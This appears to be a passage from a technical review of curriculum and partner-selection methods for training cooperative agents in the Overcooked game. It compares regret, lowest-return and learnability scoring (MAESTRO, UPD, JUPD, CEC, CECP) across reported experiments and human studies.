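The student seeks the highest return under the mixture of partners that is worst for it. Because the set of partners is finite, this game has a solution that doesn't depend on whether the student or the teacher chooses first. With that solution, the student's average return under any other mixture of the same partners is at least as high as under the worst one. Training on a uniform mixture, which is common, doesn't guarantee this.

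Villin and colleagues also consider using regret instead of return. Suppose the student earns a return of 38 out of a possible 40 with a slow partner, and 60 out of a possible 100 with a fast one. A teacher that minimises return keeps choosing the slow partner, although the student can gain only 2 more points there. A teacher that maximises regret chooses the fast one, where the student can gain 40. Villin and colleagues prefer worst-case return when the result must never fall below some threshold, as in surgery, and regret when the aim is to avoid doing much worse than was possible. If a return below 39 would be a disaster, the slow partner matters more, because the student earns only 38 with it.

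In experiments that included a cooking task with a limited view of the kitchen, this approach produced more robust students than self-play, fictitious play or training on a uniform mixture of partners. None of the fixed partners learned to cause regret, so the teacher can't make one sabotage the task. But unlike ROTATE, it also can't create a new partner to expose a weakness that the existing ones miss.

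## Teachers that choose the kitchen and the partner together

The cooperative methods covered so far choose only the partner, but the kitchen's layout affects which partners are difficult. For example, a partner that wanders does little harm in an open room but can stop all the cooking in a narrow corridor. Some methods therefore choose the kitchen and the partner together, as MAESTRO does in competitive games, but they use different scores to guide the choice.

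### New kitchens with new partners

*The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for this problem. Its random generator places up to 15 walls, the two cooks, and one or two each of the pots, onion piles, plate piles and serving points. The generator doesn't check whether the cooks can make soup in each kitchen, and about a quarter of the kitchens were unsolvable.

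Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained students with four ways of supplying kitchens. Two, domain randomisation and the robust version of Prioritized Level Replay, use the random generator unchanged. ACCEL edits high-scoring stored kitchens, for example by moving a pot or removing a wall. PAIRED trains a neural network to build kitchens in which one of two students earns more than the other. None of these methods chooses a partner, because the students train by self-play. They left out MAESTRO on the grounds that prioritised fictitious self-play doesn't adapt readily to cooperation.

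After about 400 million training steps, the students played in the five original Overcooked kitchens, which they had never seen. Even with a copy of itself as the partner, the PAIRED student averaged 13.1 points per episode, less than the 20 points for a single soup. Training on random kitchens gave 4.2 points, and level replay and ACCEL gave less than 1. An agent with the same network averaged 217 points when trained directly on the five test kitchens, so the network was capable of much higher scores.

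These results come from the best of three network designs, one that divides its processing among several small expert networks. With a plainer design, training on random kitchens did best, at 2.8 points, and PAIRED fell to 0.5.

For the test with unfamiliar partners, Ruhdorfer and colleagues used Fictitious Co-Play to train 24 partners of low, middling and high skill for each kitchen. The average returns were:

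| Kitchen | Random actions | Random kitchens | Level replay | ACCEL | PAIRED | Trained on the test kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 66.0 | 59.6 | 60.9 | 59.8 | 72.2 | 120.9 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 7.4 | 19.5 | 8.8 | 11.3 | 45.7 | 126.4 |
| Counter Circuit | 8.9 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 10.0 | 11.7 | 22.6 |
| Coordination Ring | 20.5 | 21.6 | 20.3 | 18.3 | 24.0 | 59.6 |
| Forced Coordination | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 22.1 |

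The partner earns many of these points. In Cramped Room, the partners earned 66 points alongside an agent that acted at random, and the score fell to about 60 with three of the four kinds of trained student. Averaged over the five kitchens, level replay and ACCEL did no better than random actions. PAIRED did about 10 points better, but most of that gain came from Asymmetric Advantages, where a cook can manage alone.

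The PAIRED students did worst in kitchens with narrow corridors or long distances between objects. Their scores also varied widely across mirrored and rotated versions of the same kitchen, even though the best strategy differs only in direction. Ruhdorfer and colleagues suspect that the training kitchens were too simple and open to make the students depend on a partner.

### Choosing the pair with the lowest return

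Two methods extended the choice to partners. Erlebach and Cook's RACCOON (2024), short for *Regret-based Adaptive Curricula for Cooperation*, favours partners and tasks with high regret. In *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, Won-Sang You and colleagues argue that regret is the wrong score for cooperation. They keep MAESTRO's population of frozen copies and its separate level buffers, but choose the co-player by the lowest return:

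$$\text{co-player} \in \arg\min_{\pi' \in \mathfrak{B}} \; \min_{\theta \in \Lambda(\pi')} \text{Return}(\theta, \pi')$$

Each copy's buffer holds the 1,000 kitchens where that copy and the student scored lowest, and replay favours the lowest-scoring ones. This aims to raise the student's worst result with any partner in the population, so that the student can cope with a wide range of people.

For training, they generated 6,000 kitchens on a 7 × 5 grid, removed duplicates, and used a path-finding algorithm to check that the cooks could reach every pot, plate pile, onion pile and serving point. The five test kitchens ranged from an easy one, where the cooks could work in separate areas, to one where they had to coordinate to avoid collisions.

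The test partner was a *human proxy*, a program that earlier researchers had tuned to match recorded human play. With this partner, students trained on low-return pairs scored higher in all five kitchens than students trained with MAESTRO, robust level replay or random kitchens. The averages cover 100 runs and three training seeds. Replacing regret with return also improved robust level replay in all five kitchens, so the benefit wasn't specific to how MAESTRO chooses partners. When students from different methods played together, those from both regret-based methods did worse than those trained on random kitchens.

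Won-Sang You and colleagues then recruited 20 people from the local student community. Teams of a person and a student agent trained on low-return pairs scored highest in four kitchens, but not in the hardest one. Participants also preferred this agent overall and rated it the most collaborative, although they rated the four methods similarly in the hardest kitchen.

To find out why regret did badly, the researchers sorted the 6,000 kitchens by how much a trained agent earned there with the human proxy, then tracked the mix of kitchens in the first frozen copy's buffer. The share of very hard kitchens grew during training with the lowest-return rule, while the share of easy kitchens grew with MAESTRO. They conclude that regret measures a missed opportunity without taking coordination into account, whereas return measures what the partners achieve together.

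### Why MAESTRO's buffers filled with easy kitchens

This conclusion doesn't follow for exact regret, because with a frozen partner in a given kitchen, the student can lower its regret only by earning more points. The experiments do show that one estimate of regret, positive value loss, worked badly. MAESTRO and robust level replay both used this estimate, which counts only results that were better than predicted.

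Positive value loss probably favours kitchens where points are plentiful. Suppose the value function is typically wrong by 10%. The errors are then around 20 points in a kitchen where the student earns 200, and around 2 points in one where it earns 20, so the easy kitchen gets the higher score. If a better policy could earn 220 points in the first kitchen and 120 in the second, the exact regrets would be 20 and 100, which would favour the hard kitchen.

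Even exact regret can favour kitchens where higher scores are possible. Suppose the student earns 140 of a possible 240 points in a spacious kitchen and 10 of a possible 60 in a cramped one. Its regret is 100 in the spacious kitchen and 50 in the cramped one, although it achieves 58% of the possible score in the former and only 17% in the latter. Dividing regret by the best possible return would rank the cramped kitchen higher. A drift towards high-scoring kitchens is therefore partly a problem of scale, which a better regret estimate wouldn't fix by itself.

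*The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* offers some further evidence about the regret estimates. Its level replay and ACCEL students trained on kitchens with high maximum Monte Carlo scores, which depend on value predictions, and did worse than students trained on random kitchens. PAIRED, whose regret estimate doesn't use such predictions, did better. But it also learns to build kitchens instead of filtering or editing random ones, and it lost its advantage with the plainer network. The work on partners alone provides better evidence for regret. ROTATE and GOAT also estimated regret from actual returns, and they mostly did better than teachers that looked for the lowest return.

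Screening the training kitchens also helped the lowest-return rule, because unsolvable kitchens would otherwise have gone to the top of every buffer. If a quarter of the 6,000 kitchens had been unsolvable, as with the generator in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, those 1,500 kitchens would have been more than enough to fill the 1,000 places in each copy's buffer.

In preliminary experiments for *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025) found that choosing by the lowest return led to partners that acted almost at random when a generator made new partners, and to unsolvable kitchens when the kitchens were not screened. In both cases the student stopped learning. They explain that earlier methods avoided this because they chose from a limited set of trained partners.

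Even a limited set can include partners that are too weak to be useful. In Won-Sang You and colleagues' method, the first copy joins the population after 375 episodes, when the student is probably still a poor cook, so the lowest return is likely to involve that copy. If the method uses MAESTRO's minimum-probability rule with the reported λ of 0.2 and eight copies, the copy with the lowest return appears in 82.5% of episodes. The paper doesn't report how often each copy was the partner.

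Won-Sang You and colleagues acknowledge that low-return pairs can be too hard for the student to learn from, and that past copies of one student don't provide diverse strategies. They plan to try the learnability score that Rutherford and colleagues proposed for levels in *No Regrets*.

### Partners made from the student

Ruhdorfer and colleagues apply learnability to partners in a method called *Unsupervised Partner Design* (UPD). It needs no population, because each candidate partner is a noisy copy of the current student:

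$$\pi_p = \varepsilon\,\pi_r + (1-\varepsilon)\,\pi$$

Here π is the student's policy and π<sub>r</sub> is a random policy. The method draws ε uniformly between 0 and 1 for each partner. A partner with ε = 0.3 follows the student's policy on about 70% of its steps and moves randomly on the rest. Some partners' random moves are also biased, so one may keep stepping left while another often stands still.

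The mixture comes from E3T, a 2023 method that uses a hand-set ε for each kitchen. A fixed value is unlikely to suit all of training, because a student that can barely cook early on needs a partner at least as capable as itself, while a more capable student can practise with a clumsier one.

These partners aren't trained to lower the student's return, so they can't learn to sabotage it. But because they are noisy copies of the student, they have only its skills. If the student always carries onions around the counter, they won't reliably pass onions across it. Ruhdorfer and colleagues acknowledge that their generator mainly captures differences in competence and simple movement habits.

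The selected partners still varied somewhat in their conventions. Early in training they tended to favour one direction, such as right, and later the opposite one. Ruhdorfer and colleagues suggest this happened because a partner that goes the other way violates the student's expectations and makes returns more variable, which raises the partner's score.

### The learnability score

When each episode is either a success or a failure, partners get the same score as levels did, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the student's success rate:

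| Success rate | Calculation | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 | **0.25** |
| 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.09 |

The score is the same for success rates of 0.1 and 0.9, although the student has much more room to improve at 0.1.

Overcooked returns take more than two values, so UPD uses the variance of the student's returns over ten episodes with the partner. If the student delivers one soup or none, the returns are 20 or 0 and the variance is 400*p*(1 − *p*). For the three success rates in the table, the variance is then 36, 100 and 36, which gives the same ranking.

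The method generates 8,192 partners, keeps the 512 with the highest variance and trains the student with those. It repeats the selection after every four rounds of training, so the scores have little time to go out of date. Most candidates had low returns and low learnability, and the selected partners came mainly from the middle of the range. In kitchens that require close cooperation, such as Counter Circuit, the method tended to select near-copies of the student. It selected more random partners in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages.

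### How much the selection adds

The first tests used the five original kitchens, with a separate student trained for each. The four to nine test partners per kitchen included trained agents with incompatible conventions, hand-written programs, and agents that moved at random or stood still. The average returns over the five kitchens were:

| Training method | Average return |
|---|---|
| Self-play | 40.4 |
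| Fictitious Co-Play | 45.2 |
| Maximum entropy population | 67.8 |
| E3T, fixed ε | 76.8 |
| UPD without biased moves | 85.6 |
| UPD with partners drawn at random | 90.0 |
| UPD | **94.4** |

The maximum entropy method trains a population of partners and rewards them for behaving differently from one another. This method and Fictitious Co-Play each used 48 partners, and in Forced Coordination they scored about as well as UPD or slightly better. UPD had the highest average score in the other four kitchens, though a version of UPD without selection tied with it in one of them.

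The gap between the last two rows is the effect of selecting partners by learnability, because both sets of students trained with partners from the same generator. The gap is 4.4 points, and nearly four-fifths of it comes from Asymmetric Advantages, where the score rose from 164 to 181. There was no difference in Counter Circuit. Most of UPD's advantage over E3T therefore comes from varying the partners rather than selecting them. Ruhdorfer and colleagues think a broad range of competence may already provide a natural curriculum.

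Comparisons with the population methods are less clear, because only E3T and UPD gave the student an extra network that uses the partner's last five moves to predict its next action. Part of their lead may come from that network.

The selection also takes many simulated steps. If each scoring episode lasts the usual 400 steps, one round of selection takes 8,192 × 10 × 400, or about 33 million steps. At the reported settings, a run would need about 60 such rounds, or about 2 billion steps, compared with 50 million steps of training. Ruhdorfer and colleagues allowed the population methods twice as many training steps as UPD, but this comparison doesn't count the scoring steps. A full run still takes only minutes, because the simulator runs thousands of games in parallel on a graphics processor.

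Twelve people then played with four of the agents in three kitchens, 144 games in total. They scored more points with UPD's students than with students trained by self-play, E3T or the maximum entropy population. They also rated UPD's students as more adaptive, more human-like and less frustrating. The study didn't include the version with randomly drawn partners, so it doesn't show whether people benefit from the selection. A 2026 conference version of *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* also reports strong results in Level-Based Foraging.

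Noisy partners may suit Overcooked particularly well. *OvercookedV2* (2025) finds that agents in this game usually fail with a new partner because they end up in unfamiliar situations, and that incompatible conventions are a smaller problem. For example, a partner that moves at a slightly different time can cause the agent to fail completely. Training on a wider range of situations nearly closed the gap between playing with familiar and new partners. A partner that makes random moves also leads the student into unfamiliar situations, so UPD's results in Overcooked may not carry over to tasks where the main difficulty is agreeing on a convention.

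### Learnability for pairs

Ruhdorfer and colleagues' joint version, JUPD, chooses kitchens as well as partners. It pairs each candidate partner with a random kitchen, scores the pair over several episodes with the current student, and stores it in a single buffer rather than one per partner. Because JUPD scores the kitchen and partner together, a kitchen that is hard only with a certain kind of partner can rank high, provided the generator happens to produce that combination.

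Raw variance would cause a problem here, because kitchens differ in how many points they offer. A student that earns 180 or 220 points in an easy kitchen, each half of the time, has a variance of 400. In a hard kitchen where it earns 0 or 20, also half of the time, the variance is only 100, although the student fails completely in every second episode. JUPD therefore divides the variance by the square of the average return:

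$$\ell = \frac{\text{Var}(R)}{\text{Mean}(R)^2}$$

The easy kitchen now scores 0.01 and the hard one scores 1.

This correction also changes which success rates score highest. If every return is either 0 or one fixed amount, the formula reduces to (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the success rate. Success rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 then score 9, 1 and 0.11, so the pair that succeeds least often scores highest. In this case, JUPD behaves much like the lowest-return rule, except that the score is undefined for a pair with no successes, because both the variance and the average are 0.

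Chance strongly affects these scores. Suppose the student succeeds with a pair 1% of the time. Over ten scoring episodes, it has about a 9% chance of succeeding exactly once, which would give the pair a score of 9. The teacher would then treat the pair like one on which the student succeeds 10% of the time. The effect is less extreme in a kitchen where the student delivers a varying number of soups.

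The tests used a 5 × 5 version of *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* and the three original kitchens that fit on such a grid. All methods trained for a billion steps. The test partners were again new to the students, and the average returns were:

| Choice of kitchen | Choice of partner | Cramped Room | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Copy of the student | 41.4 | 20.3 | 12.7 |
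| Learnability | Noisy copy, ε = 0.5 | 81.7 | 41.1 | 7.4 |
| Random | Random | 86.4 | 53.6 | 9.7 |
| JUPD, chosen as a pair | JUPD, chosen as a pair | **97.0** | **60.0** | **17.1** |

JUPD did best in all three kitchens, beating the method that drew kitchens and partners at random by about 8 points on average. Both methods had a spread of 4 to 8 points between training runs in most kitchens, so the advantage is moderate. Varying kitchens and partners at random was already a strong baseline, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines the same two kinds of variety.

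Choosing kitchens by learnability with a fixed kind of partner did worse than choosing both the kitchen and the partner at random. This suggests that selecting kitchens can't make up for a narrow range of partners. But the experiment didn't test a method that ranks kitchens and partners separately by learnability and then combines them. So JUPD's lead could come from using learnability for both choices, and scoring them as pairs might add little.

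These results aren't comparable with those of the original challenge, where returns were much lower, because the joint experiment used smaller kitchens and different test partners. Forced Coordination remained hard in both, and even JUPD averaged less than one soup there.

### Regret, return and learnability on three pairs

An invented example shows how the scores differ. Success earns 1 and failure earns 0, so the average return is the success rate:

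| Kitchen and partner | Student's return | Best possible return | Regret | Learnability | JUPD's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable kitchen, any partner | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| Narrow kitchen, unfamiliar convention | 0.1 | 0.9 | **0.8** | 0.09 | **9** |
| Open kitchen, erratic partner | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 | **0.25** | 1 |

The lowest-return rule picks the unsolvable kitchen. If screening removes that kitchen, the rule picks the narrow one, as regret does. Regret could still be the better score despite Won-Sang You and colleagues' good results, because their screening removed many of the cases in which the lowest return is misleading.

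Ranking by learnability selects the erratic partner, although even the best response would raise the success rate by only 0.05. Most of the variation in success with this partner comes from its random moves. UPD is vulnerable to this error because it makes its partners by adding random moves. If the best response could always succeed with the erratic partner, the learnability score would be the same but the pair would be useful for training, so the score alone isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

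Regret can distinguish them, but estimating it well may require training another agent for each pair of kitchen and partner. Return and learnability can be estimated from the student's own episodes alone.

The choice also depends on whether the student can learn from the hardest pairs. If its success rate in the narrow kitchen fell from 0.1 to 0, the regret would rise to 0.9 while learnability fell to 0. A teacher using exact regret would keep sending the student there, but the student might learn nothing without any successes. Small rewards for intermediate steps, such as putting an onion in a pot, can help it start learning. A teacher using learnability would leave the pair out until practice elsewhere had led to an occasional success. This saves training time, but learnability gives no guarantee about the worst case, since the teacher can ignore a pair on which the student always fails.

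None of these experiments compared all three scores on the same kitchens and partners. Researchers could do this by training best responses for a few hundred kitchen-partner pairs in the 5 × 5 kitchens, then giving each teacher the same pairs and the same total number of steps, including steps used for scoring.

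## Whether random variety is enough

A teacher has to score each pair of level and partner, which takes time that could go into training. The alternative is to draw both at random from a very wide range and train for longer. JUPD's small lead over random kitchens and partners suggests that this could work well.

Random sampling also avoids several problems that affect teachers. It needs no regret estimate, so a biased estimate can't distort its choice of pairs, and it stores no scores that could go out of date. It can't get stuck on pairs whose regret no student could remove. Every episode trains the student, unlike in MAESTRO. A student trained on random pairs maximises its average return over those pairs, which is close to what most tests measure.

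### Self-play across many kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, left out partner variety altogether. In their method, *Cross-Environment Cooperation* (CEC), a single agent trains by self-play in randomly generated kitchens. This is domain randomisation with a copy of the student as the partner:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[V^{\theta}(\pi,\pi)\right]$$

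Their generator starts with the walls of one of the five original Overcooked kitchens. It puts a pot, an onion pile, a plate pile and a serving point where a cook can reach them, adds a second set on the remaining walls, and rotates about half of the kitchens 90 degrees. It can produce up to 1.16 × 10<sup>17</sup> kitchens, all solvable, and it rejects any with objects in the same places as a test kitchen. Training took 3 billion steps, which is about five hours on one graphics processor at the simulator's top speed of 10 million steps per minute.

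Jha and colleagues then used the five original kitchens to test pairs of agents from separate training runs. CEC averaged 130.5 points, more than self-play, Fictitious Co-Play or E3T agents, which had trained for just as long in the kitchen where they were tested. On 100 new kitchens from the generator, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored zero, while CEC still did well. Training a CEC agent for another 100 million steps in one original kitchen improved its results there but made it worse in the new ones.

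These scores are far higher than those of the students trained in random kitchens in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*. However, CEC trained for more than seven times as many steps, and all its training kitchens were solvable. They also had the same walls as the test kitchens, so only the positions of the objects and cooks were new. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well CEC would perform in kitchens with an unfamiliar floor plan.

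Eighty people recruited online also played with the agents, half in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring. CEC scored higher with people than self-play or Fictitious Co-Play, but lower than E3T. However, participants rated CEC as more adaptive, less frustrating and more enjoyable to play with than E3T, and it bumped into them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC learned a general habit of getting out of the way, and that this can lower the score when the person is following a poor strategy.

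### Why new kitchens help with new partners

Jha and colleagues argue that varying the kitchen helps an agent that has only ever played with itself cope with strangers. In a fixed kitchen, they say, the agent can memorise a sequence of moves, such as going to the third square from the left and picking something up. When the objects move every episode, it has to learn what pots and onions are for. In Counter Circuit, one self-play agent learned to go round clockwise and another anticlockwise, and the two struggled to work together, but a CEC agent could work with either.

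The test was a simple grid game where two agents earn points by standing on different green squares. Self-play agents settle on a rule such as "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails with a partner that learned the opposite. CEC agents, which trained with random starting positions and goals, scored 0.93 on a normalised scale when they played a held-out level with a new partner. A perfectly adapting agent would score about 0.96.

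But varying the levels only breaks conventions that depend on the level. A convention like "put onions on the third counter square" stops working when the counter moves, but "always go round clockwise" works in every kitchen with a loop, as long as both cooks follow it, so self-play doesn't train the agent out of it. In a version of the grid game with four rewarded solutions instead of two, CEC's score with new partners fell to 0.40. That was still better than Fictitious Co-Play (0.25) and self-play (0.08), though both had trained on the test level.

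### Adding a population of partners

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, by Patrick Zhang and colleagues, adds partner variety to this method. They call the result *Cross-Environment Co-Play* (CECP), and it has two stages:

1. Train several partners separately with CEC, using different random seeds, and save early, middle and late versions of each.
2. Freeze the partners, then train the student with a random partner in a random kitchen each episode.

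Neither stage depends on how well the student is doing. The student trained with six partners and their saved versions, and two more partners were kept for testing.

The student also has to predict what will happen next. A recurrent network summarises the episode so far as a list of numbers, *z*<sub>t</sub>. One part of the student chooses its move, *a*<sub>t</sub>, from this summary, and another part uses the summary and the move to predict the next state, *s*<sub>t+1</sub>. The full objective is

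$$\max\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\pi'}\left[V^{\theta}(\pi,\pi')\right] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(s_{t+1}\mid z_t, a_t)\right]$$

where *p* is the probability that the student gave to the state that actually followed, and λ sets the weight of the prediction loss. The next state depends partly on the partner's move, so good predictions require the summary to contain information about the partner as well as the kitchen.

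### The four-way foraging test

Zhang and colleagues separated the two kinds of variety in a foraging game. The game's grid has two goals, and two agents are rewarded only while they both stand on the same one. The test combined familiar or new goal locations with a familiar or new partner.

Every method did well with familiar goals and a familiar partner. Self-play and Fictitious Co-Play failed when the goals moved. CEC handled new goals but did worse with a new partner. Only CECP coped when both were new, scoring about twice as much as CEC.

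One would expect this if some conventions carry over from one level to another. For example, one agent might always choose the upper goal and another the lower one. Each agent would meet a copy of itself at the same goal wherever the goals are, but the two agents would always go to different goals.

### Kitchens and people

In Overcooked, CECP had the highest average score over the five original kitchens when agents from separate runs played together. It had not trained in those kitchens, while the methods that vary only the partner had trained in each one separately. Those methods failed on 100 new generated kitchens, where CECP again beat CEC. CECP also did best when playing with programs trained to imitate recorded human play.

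The 73 human participants each played a 200-step game with six kinds of agent, in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. CECP scored significantly higher than the other five in both kitchens, and participants found it more adaptive and less frustrating. But the study included neither E3T, which had scored higher than CEC with people in Jha and colleagues' experiment, nor any agent trained with a regret-based teacher.

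The CECP students did adapt to their partners. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the student holds an onion, the upper pot needs one more onion, and the nearer pot needs two. With a well-trained partner, the student tends to use the nearer pot and leave the last onion to the partner. With a poorly trained partner, it more often fills the upper pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking.

### What produced the improvement

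Removing the prediction loss clearly lowered CECP's scores with agents from other runs throughout training. Random variety therefore doesn't fully explain those scores, because the student also needed help to learn from that variety. CECP differs from CEC in both its partners and its prediction loss, and Zhang and colleagues don't report CEC with the prediction loss added. That test would show how much the partners contribute by themselves.

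The computing budgets differ too. Training six partners and one student for 3 billion steps each takes 21 billion steps, seven times as many as training a single CEC agent. Jha and colleagues found that CEC was still improving when they stopped training, so longer training might close some of the gap.

Predicting the partner may also help more in Overcooked than elsewhere. In *JaxAHT*, a student with an explicit model of its partner did much better than an ordinary one in two Overcooked kitchens, about the same in foraging, and clearly worse in a small version of Hanabi. The proposed reason is that cooks must take complementary roles, so the best move depends heavily on what the partner is doing.

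Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier attempt to combine both kinds of variety did poorly. Jha and colleagues trained CEC with E3T's noisy partners, which act at random about half of the time. The score in the original kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2, and during training the agent earned about half as much as ordinary CEC. They thought noisy partners in changing kitchens would require larger networks and longer training. CECP's frozen partners may be easier to learn from, because the student can work out what a consistent partner will do. Ruhdorfer and colleagues, however, got good results with noisy partners in smaller kitchens by varying the amount of noise.

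Training with a wide range of partners and levels can also fail with a different learning method. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, trained sequence models on records of agents playing with many partners in OvercookedV2, a version of the game in which cooks see only part of the kitchen. The models were supposed to adapt from the history of play, without further training. With unseen partners or in unseen kitchens, they often did worse than simple random baselines and showed no clear improvement over repeated episodes. These models learned from recordings instead of by trial and error, so the result counts less against CECP than against the idea that variety is enough for any learner.

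### Leaving it to a language model

Scale can also come from outside the game. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, asked large language models to write the player as a computer program. The model receives the rules, writes a program and revises it based on how it plays with a copy of itself. The program plays with no other partner during this process, but the instructions require it to work with partners written independently.

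The programs scored highest with independently written partners in all six OvercookedV2 kitchens tested. In one kitchen where the players have to agree on a convention during the game, programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 218 points when paired across separate runs, compared with 23 for the best earlier method.

Separate runs of one model may make the same arbitrary choices. Chirra and colleagues partly address this concern by showing that programs from different model families also work together. Their method shows that an agent can learn to cooperate with strangers without a curriculum of partners, if it starts with enough general knowledge. It uses neither random nor regret-guided training, so it doesn't settle which is better.

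### When random sampling should fail

Random sampling should do badly when the level and co-player pairs the student can learn from are rare. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and a student plays perfectly except on 1% of pairs, where it always fails. Its average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible, so training on the average provides little incentive to improve. Its largest regret could still be 1, and an ideal regret-based teacher would choose the failing pairs almost exclusively.

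Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether random variety is enough in single-agent games. In one game, a mouse has to find cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner of a maze during training. A mouse that runs to the corner does well in training but fails when the cheese is elsewhere. With random sampling, the cheese had to be elsewhere in about 10% of training levels before the mouse reliably learned to look for it. With regret-based methods, 1% was enough. The threshold for random sampling was also about 10% in a second game, but 1% was enough in a third.

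The advantage depends on finding the rare levels and scoring them correctly. The method that edits stored levels succeeded in all three games when given exact regret, even when only one random level in 100,000 was informative. When it estimated regret from the student's own best return, it did worse than random sampling in a game about collecting keys and opening chests, because the student seldom did well on the informative levels by chance.

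Informative cases can be even rarer when levels and partners are chosen in pairs. CECP's 3 billion training steps are about 11.7 million episodes of 256 steps. If the student has a weakness that appears only in one kitchen in 10,000, and only with one of six equally common partners, it would meet that combination about 195 times. A teacher that identified the combination could replay it thousands of times. But replay wouldn't help with a partner that isn't in the population, and with only six partners and their saved versions, this may be the bigger limitation.

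Some evidence suggests that sampling partners uniformly leaves such weaknesses. In a kitchen called Circuit, Villin and colleagues found that a student trained on a uniform mixture of partner scenarios failed to improve in at least one of them, where its return stayed close to zero. Choosing scenarios by regret or by lowest return appeared to speed up learning. Lowest return worked better than regret, possibly because the best responses used to calculate regret were too approximate.

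### The missing comparison

No study seems to have compared random pairs of levels and co-players with regret-guided pairs at equal compute. The closest is *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, where training in random kitchens did better than MAESTRO in one test. But the students in random kitchens trained with copies of themselves, so the study didn't test any method with random partners.

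A fair test would give every method the same kitchen generator, partner population, student network (including the prediction loss) and total number of steps. The total should include any steps used to score pairs or train best responses. The test could compare these ways of choosing pairs:

| Choice of training pairs | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Random kitchen and partner | Baseline |
| Random, with many easy kitchens | Shows whether easy practice explains a teacher's gain |
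| Kitchens and partners ranked separately by regret | Shows whether scoring them as pairs matters |
| Pairs ranked by estimated regret | The practical method |
| Pairs ranked using trained best responses | Shows how much errors in the estimate cost |

The second row comes from work on four-legged robots. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026) found that random sampling at full difficulty was never among the best methods. But random sampling that included easy training levels did as well as the best curricula on every robot when tested on fairly easy random levels. For one robot, a different method would have won if the tests had used only random levels, so the comparison should include kitchens designed by people.

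The most informative thing to vary would be how often hard pairs appear, from perhaps one in ten to one in a million. If Abdel Sadek and colleagues' results carry over to partners, random sampling should keep up with the teacher when hard pairs are common and fall behind as they become rarer, until even the teacher can't find them. Average scores could hide this difference, so the test should also report each student's regret on the hard pairs.
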